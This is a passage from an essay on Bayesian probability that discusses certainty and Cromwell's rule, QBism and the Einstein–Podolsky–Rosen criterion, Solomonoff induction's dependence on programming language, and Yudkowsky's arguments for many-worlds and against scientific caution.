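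Betting gives another reason to follow it. If Alice is certain that a bridge will hold, she should be willing to promise someone a million dollars if it collapses and ask nothing in return. She could lose money on this bet but could never gain any. It isn't a Dutch book, because she won't necessarily lose, so the ordinary coherence of Ramsey and de Finetti allows it. In 1955 the physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony proposed a stricter kind of coherence that rules out such bets.

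Yudkowsky goes further than Lindley by applying the advice to arithmetic. He has a point, because the standard theory requires probability 1 for every logical truth, including those that nobody has proved yet. A mathematician who is 95% sure of a theorem before she checks the proof is incoherent by this standard, though sensible. But banning probability 1 does not help her, because she needs rules for people who haven't finished thinking, and these would have to explain why 95% is reasonable.

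*Infinite Certainty* ends with a quotation from Rafal Smigrodski, who dislikes assigning a probability of 1 because he could "never undo it". This assumes that he always updates by conditionalization. In his note on the Bayes rule, Stacey denies that Alice has to conditionalize, and his argument also applies to a probability of 1, so she can be certain of something on Sunday and doubt it on Monday without being incoherent on either day.

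A QBist who is certain of something on Sunday must also be certain that she will still be certain of it on Monday. Under the reflection principle, her Sunday probability is the average of her possible Monday probabilities, and that average can be 1 only if she gives no weight to any lower figure. She can still abandon a mistaken certainty, but she cannot plan for doing so, whereas someone who starts at 0.9999 can do both.

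### Certainty about a photon

QBists use probability 1 all the time, because it is part of the standard description of quantum systems. Suppose Alice assigns a photon the state for vertical polarization. The Born rule then gives a probability of 1 that it will pass a vertical filter, and 1/2 that it will pass a filter tilted at 45 degrees. For every pure state, the most definite kind of quantum state, some measurement has a result with probability 1. A follower of Cromwell's rule could argue that, because no laboratory is perfect, Alice should choose a slightly less definite state that gives 0.9999. QBists have no reason to forbid this, but they deny that she could learn anything about the photon from a probability of 1 that she couldn't learn from 0.9999.

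Fuchs and Stacey make this the second of three tenets in their 2025 paper. They compare Alice to someone who believes wholeheartedly that their partner will never cheat, though the partner may cheat anyway. Alice should likewise fully expect the photon to pass, and this is the best bet she can make given her other beliefs, but the quantum state she assigns does not prevent the photon from being blocked.

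David Mermin (2018), in *Making better sense of quantum mechanics*, explains why QBists cannot make an exception for probability 1. A physicist can define a pure state by naming one measurement result that has probability 1. If some fact about the photon determined that probability, it would also determine the whole state, including the probability of 1/2 for the tilted filter. All of Alice's probabilities for the photon would then be objective.

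This puts QBists in conflict with an argument that Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen published in 1935. In a version with polarized light, Alice keeps one photon of a pair and sends the other to a distant laboratory. For a suitable pair, if hers passes a vertical filter, she can predict with probability 1 that the other would pass one too. The same is true if both filters are tilted at 45 degrees. According to the three physicists' criterion of reality, if we can predict a quantity with certainty without disturbing the system, some element of reality corresponds to it. If Alice's measurement does not disturb the distant photon, then whether that photon would pass either filter must already have been settled. No quantum state gives probability 1 to both outcomes, so either quantum mechanics leaves something out or her measurement affects the distant photon.

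QBists reject the criterion. In *An Introduction to QBism* (2013), Fuchs, Mermin and Schack say that Einstein and his colleagues mistook a very firm personal judgment for a fact about the world. When Alice measures her photon, she changes only her expectations about the other photon. Itamar Pitowsky had already argued in *Betting on the Outcomes of Measurements* (2002) that any Bayesian should be sceptical of the criterion, because certainty is a degree of belief and carries no information about causes.

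The philosopher Tim Maudlin says in *What Bell Did* (2014) that the criterion is analytic, meaning true because of what its words mean, and he thinks nobody can coherently deny it. He argues that if a system is certain to do something, something in its physical state must ensure that it does. Glick and Boge reply in *Is the Reality Criterion Analytic?* (2019) that he is assuming what he needs to prove, since for a personalist only people are certain. They also imagine an oracle who can see the future result of a random process. She would be right to be certain of the result, even though nothing in the present determines it.

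Their other example works even if probabilities are objective. A dart with a perfectly sharp tip has probability 0 of hitting any given point on the board, yet it hits one. So an event with probability 0 can happen, and an event with probability 1, such as missing that point, can fail to happen. The dart is also a problem for Yudkowsky, because if infinitely many points all had the same probability above 0, the total would exceed 1. He could answer that real darts are blunt and that nobody has ever measured anything infinite, but he would then have to give up the standard mathematics of continuous quantities, in which exact values usually have probability 0.

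Glick and Boge show that the criterion is not true by definition, but it might still be a reasonable way to explain why Alice's predictions keep coming true. Caves, Fuchs and Schack, in *Subjective probability and quantum certainty*, answer that Bell's theorem rules out local "instruction sets" that would fix the results in advance. They add that such instructions could not make someone who is already certain more certain. Their reply explains why Alice's confidence needs no hidden mechanism, but not why her predictions come true, and Fuchs and Stacey accept that nature acts "without a mechanism underneath".

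The QBist position can also sound contradictory. Alice seems to be saying, "I am certain that the photon will pass, but it is not certain that it will." *In defence of non-ontic accounts of quantum states* (Friederich 2012) relates this to Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It is raining, but I don't believe it." On Friederich's own account, which also denies that quantum states are features of the world, the problem disappears if "it is certain" requires only that the photon will in fact pass. A QBist can say that nothing forces the photon to pass and still have no doubt that it will. But if Alice hesitates over the million-dollar promise because nothing forces the photon to pass, her probability is not really 1, and she should follow Yudkowsky's advice and lower it.

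## Priors, Solomonoff induction and the claim to reason better than scientists

If there is an exactly right probability before any experiment, there must also be an exactly right prior. LessWrong rationalists often look for it in Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021) explains the method through a conversation between Ashley, a computer scientist who has never heard of it, and Blaine, an enthusiast. In Arbital's copy of the dialogue, *Solomonoff induction*, Blaine describes the method as Bayesian updating on "a mixture of all computable probability distributions".

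### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff induction treats data as a string of 0s and 1s, and each hypothesis as a computer program that prints such a string. You choose a programming language and give each n-bit program a weight of 2^(−n), so every extra bit halves the weight. No program may be the beginning of another, or the weights could add up to more than 1. You then drop every program whose output contradicts the data, and the weights of the rest give your probabilities for the next digit.

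Suppose the data so far are 0101010101. A 10-bit program prints 01 over and over, and a 30-bit program prints the same ten digits and then 1s forever. Both fit the data. The first has a weight of 2^(−10), about one in a thousand, and the second has 2^(−30), about one in a billion. If these were the only programs, the odds that the next digit is 0 would be 2^20 to one, or about a million to one. If a 1 appears instead, you drop the first program and keep the second. For programs that assign each digit a probability, you multiply each program's weight by the probability it gave to the digit that appears, as Bayes' theorem requires.

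Yudkowsky likes the method because it turns Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple hypotheses, into arithmetic and would learn any pattern a computer can produce. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains the mathematical guarantee behind this. Suppose a predictor loses 1 bit for giving the correct digit a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, and nothing for 1. Then over a string of any length, the mixture of all the programs loses at most n bits more than any program with weight 2^(−n). This is because the mixture's probability for the string is a weighted sum, to which that program contributes 2^(−n) times its own probability for the string.

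But a guarantee of the same form holds for any positive weights that add up to at most 1. Someone could give the thousand largest weights to long programs and still learn every pattern eventually. The predictor's success therefore doesn't depend on a preference for short programs. This is one reason to doubt that Solomonoff induction gives Occam's razor a foundation, which Sterkenburg also questions.

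### The choice of language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Another language could have a short built-in command for "ten alternating digits, then 1s" and no easy way to repeat 01. The 30-bit program would shrink to 10 bits and the 10-bit program would grow to 30, making the odds a million to one that the next digit is 1. This language looks contrived to us because of the patterns we already expect to see, and the method was meant to replace such expectations with a formula.

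In early 2024, blakestacey made a similar complaint on SneerClub, where gerikson, titotal and self were discussing Solomonoff induction and its poor Wikipedia article. He called the term a noise that rationalists make to pass off a preconceived idea as the simplest one, "burying all the tacit assumptions that actual experience would let them recognize". He gave no example and didn't mention programming languages, but the choice of language is the kind of assumption he describes. It is easy to overlook when someone calls a theory "simpler" without writing out any programs.

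The usual reply is that data eventually outweigh the choice of language. An interpreter, a program of fixed length, can translate one language into another. If it is 100 bits long, switching languages adds at most 100 bits to the length of any hypothesis, however much data comes in. Suppose a strange language needs 30 bits to describe a fair coin and only 10 bits to describe one that lands heads three times in four. If the coin is fair, each toss favours the correct hypothesis by about 0.2 bits on average, so about 100 tosses make up the 20-bit difference.

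This works for coins, but less well for hypotheses that differ only about the distant future. If two programs agree on the first million digits, seeing those digits won't change the odds between them. If two theories always make the same predictions, no amount of data will change the odds, and the choice of language permanently affects them.

### An ideal that no computer can run

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. To find which programs to drop, it would have to compute what each one will print, but some programs run forever without printing another digit, and no general method can identify them all.

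Better programming cannot solve this problem. Sterkenburg presents an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam used in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's formal logic of induction. For any computable predictor of binary digits, another program can run the predictor and output, at each step, the digit to which it gives the lower probability, or 0 if the two are equal. If the predictor gives 1 a probability of 0.9, for example, the program outputs 0. The predictor therefore never gives the correct digit a probability above 0.5, and after 1,000 digits its total log loss is at least 1,000 bits. Because a program generates these digits, they follow a computable pattern, so every computable predictor misses some computable pattern.

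Solomonoff's presentation was not fully rigorous, and the mathematician Leonid Levin later made it precise. In Levin's version, a computer can approach the correct weights from below by running more programs for longer, but it can never determine how close it is. Sterkenburg argues that a more general form of Putnam's argument defeats this attempt too. Even a perfect Solomonoff predictor would be guaranteed to succeed only if the data had a computable source. The statistician Mark Schervish joked that, as far as he knew, nature was not bound by statisticians' computing limits.

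Yudkowsky defends Solomonoff induction as an ideal by comparing it to computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, and in 1950 Claude Shannon explained how one could. No computer could search every line of play to the end, but Shannon had shown what a solution would look like. Yudkowsky thinks Solomonoff induction does the same for learning. In a comment on the dialogue, the user gjm objects that even Shannon's full search is a finite task, and that a reduced version could have run on hardware Shannon was able to build. No computer, however powerful, could run Solomonoff induction. The comparison is therefore weak, though the ideal can still be used to prove what is possible in principle.

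They cannot assume that an approximation will predict nearly as well. On SneerClub, titotal compared this hope to splashing hard at a river because Moses parted the water with his hands. Neth (2022) makes the point more exactly in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. Defenders answer the language problem by saying that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate, and the computability problem by offering computable approximations. But these approximations do not always converge, so people who use them cannot rely on convergence to make the choice of language harmless.

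### Müller's argument for a single right answer

Stacey's published argument against a uniquely correct prior is the reply to Müller that he wrote with Fuchs, which does not mention LessWrong. Müller thinks the distinction between objective and personalist Bayesianism is artificial. Personalists let people assign different probabilities because their backgrounds differ, but Müller considers one person with a fixed background. He writes x for everything she knows, sees and remembers now, and y for what she will experience next, and says there should be one correct P(y|x), since "you only have what you have". In his own physics, he gets such probabilities from algorithmic probability, which gives programs the same 2^(−n) weights as Solomonoff induction.

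Fuchs and Stacey deny that anyone ever has such an x, and they also say that even a single agent has more than one acceptable probability assignment. They agree with van Fraassen that assigning a probability always involves a "leap of faith", an idea they trace to the philosopher William James. They also suspect that the world is unfinished, in which case nobody should expect a finished set of beliefs about it.

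The claim that nobody has an x is the weaker part of this reply, because Müller could answer that Alice's memories have some definite content even if she can't list it, just as she has an exact weight without knowing it. The claim that more than one assignment is acceptable is stronger, and the mathematics of Solomonoff induction supports it. Even if x is a known string of digits, the algorithmic P(y|x) depends on the language. Müller tried to solve this problem in 2010 by giving the computers themselves probabilities, based on how easily other computers can emulate them, and he proved that this method fails.

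According to Sterkenburg, the "Bayesian establishment view", which he traces to Ramsey, de Finetti and the statistician L. J. Savage, also denies that there is a universal prior. Anyone who takes this view must allow some strange beliefs. Suppose Bob has seen a coin land heads 1,000 times in a row and is 99% sure that it will land tails next. He may have started with a prior that strongly favoured 1,000 heads followed by tails. If so, he is coherent and has conditionalized correctly, so he has broken no rule.

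The Born rule gives QBists further grounds for criticizing someone's probabilities. For the symmetric reference measurement on a qubit, it caps the probability of each result at 1/2, so a physicist who gives one of them 0.9 has to change something. The rule does not help with Bob's coin. A follower of Solomonoff can say that Bob's prior is wrong, but only after choosing a programming language, because some languages have a short command for "1,000 heads, then tails". The objective Bayesian's advantage is therefore smaller than it looks. Still, most of us are more confident that Bob is wrong than we are in any theory of priors, and personalists cannot turn that confidence into a rule.

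### Many-worlds

Yudkowsky's main example of Bayesian reasoning reaching an answer before science is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957. A quantum state can be written as a wavefunction, which changes smoothly according to Schrödinger's equation. If the equation also applies to detectors and people, after a measurement with two possible results the wavefunction contains one physicist who sees the first result and another who sees the second. Textbooks add a rule called collapse, which removes one of them. Everett left out this rule and accepted that both physicists exist.

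Many-worlds and collapse theories make practically the same predictions, so Yudkowsky thinks the choice between them has to rest on the prior. He measures simplicity by the length of a program, regardless of how much it outputs. For example, a program that prints every whole number in turn is much shorter than one that prints a single random thousand-digit number. By this standard, extra worlds don't make a theory more complex, but a collapse rule does. If that rule took 20 bits to write, the prior odds would favor many-worlds by about a million to one. In *Why Quantum*, he says that physicists who deny many-worlds are making "specific errors of probability theory".

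A critic who commented on that essay agrees that applying Occam's razor by counting worlds is a mistake, but objects that many-worlds has no relativistic version and no derivation of the Born rule's probabilities, on which all of quantum theory's predictions depend. The objection about relativity is weaker, because relativistic quantum theories still contain superpositions. The objection about probabilities is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's argument from program length, because in Solomonoff induction a program has to print what one observer sees. A program that computes the whole wavefunction computes every possible series of results at once. To print Alice's results, it needs more code to pick out one observer and to weight the alternatives by the Born rule. This code does much the same job as the collapse rule, and Yudkowsky has not shown that it is shorter. If the two theories make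 the same predictions, new data will not correct a bad choice of programming language.

Aaronson is more sympathetic in *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*. He calls many-worlds the "obvious, straightforward" reading of quantum mechanics, provided that the theory describes the whole universe and no later discovery changes it. But he finds the step from interference experiments to the existence of other worlds "brittle". This is a reasonable worry, since nobody has done an interference experiment that includes a human observer.

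Yudkowsky also assumes that the wavefunction is physical, so its collapse would be a physical event. For QBists, collapse is only a change in Alice's expectations, so removing it would not make the laws of nature any simpler. His argument against collapse therefore does not refute QBism. *Debugging the Quantum Physics Sequence*, a LessWrong essay, criticizes Yudkowsky for leaving a whole class of rival interpretations unaddressed.

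Fuchs and Stacey, for their part, reject the idea that Schrödinger's equation describes a physical process, which many-worlds requires. They consider the reference measurement at two possible times, t₀ and t₁, and relate Alice's probabilities for its results by

P(Hⱼ at t₁) = Σ [(d+1)P(Hᵢ at t₀) − 1/d] P(H′ⱼ|Hᵢ)

Here H′ⱼ is a result of a measurement at t₀ that is equivalent to getting Hⱼ at t₁. The formula is the Born rule again. Suppose Alice's probabilities for the four results on a qubit at t₀ are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. If she expects a magnetic field to rotate the qubit suitably, her probabilities for t₁ are 1/6, 1/2, 1/6 and 1/6. Fuchs and Stacey say that the conditional probabilities connecting the two lists are just as personal as the lists.

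They conclude that QBism cannot be a version of many-worlds, although some Everettians also call their probabilities Bayesian. They call it superficial to say, as the physicist Sean Carroll suggested, that QBism is "an effective coping strategy" for people who do not want to accept many-worlds. Their formula shows that a QBist can use quantum theory without believing in a physical wavefunction. But it doesn't rule one out, because an Everettian can accept the formula and say that a real wavefunction explains why it works.

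### Outdoing scientists

Even if many-worlds is true, it is a poor example of Bayesians outdoing scientists. A physicist proposed it half a century before Yudkowsky wrote about it, many physicists accept it, and no experiment has confirmed it over its rivals. Showing that a method finds answers early requires cases where scientists later confirmed those answers.

Yudkowsky has made an even bolder claim, that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a computational physicist calls this wrong or at least misleading. At 30 frames a second, three frames cover a fifteenth of a second, in which an apple dropped from rest falls about 2 centimetres. Near the Earth's surface, general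 relativity changes Newton's predictions by roughly one part in a billion, so the two predicted positions would differ by less than the width of an atom. The claim is trivially true of a Solomonoff predictor, which gives every program some weight before the first frame, but three frames could not show that general relativity deserves more weight than Newton's theory.

Yudkowsky understands why scientists want experiments. In *Science Isn't Strict Enough*, he traces their caution to "the distrust of grand schemas" and to doubts about how rational people are. These doubts also apply to someone who estimates a program's length without writing it.

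The blogger Scott Alexander defended the LessWrong community in 2015 after another writer, Chris Hallquist, accused it of hostility to scientific rationality. In *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*, Alexander says that he knows nothing about quantum mechanics and does not want to argue about it. He points out that Hallquist considers many-worlds reasonable but objects that Yudkowsky did not tell readers to study physicists who disagree. Hallquist had ended his own book on arguments for the resurrection of Jesus with similar advice. Yudkowsky had in fact warned readers early in his series that many scientists rejected his view and that he would leave out their arguments at first. But the warning gives readers no reason to trust his judgment over that of the physicists who disagree with him.
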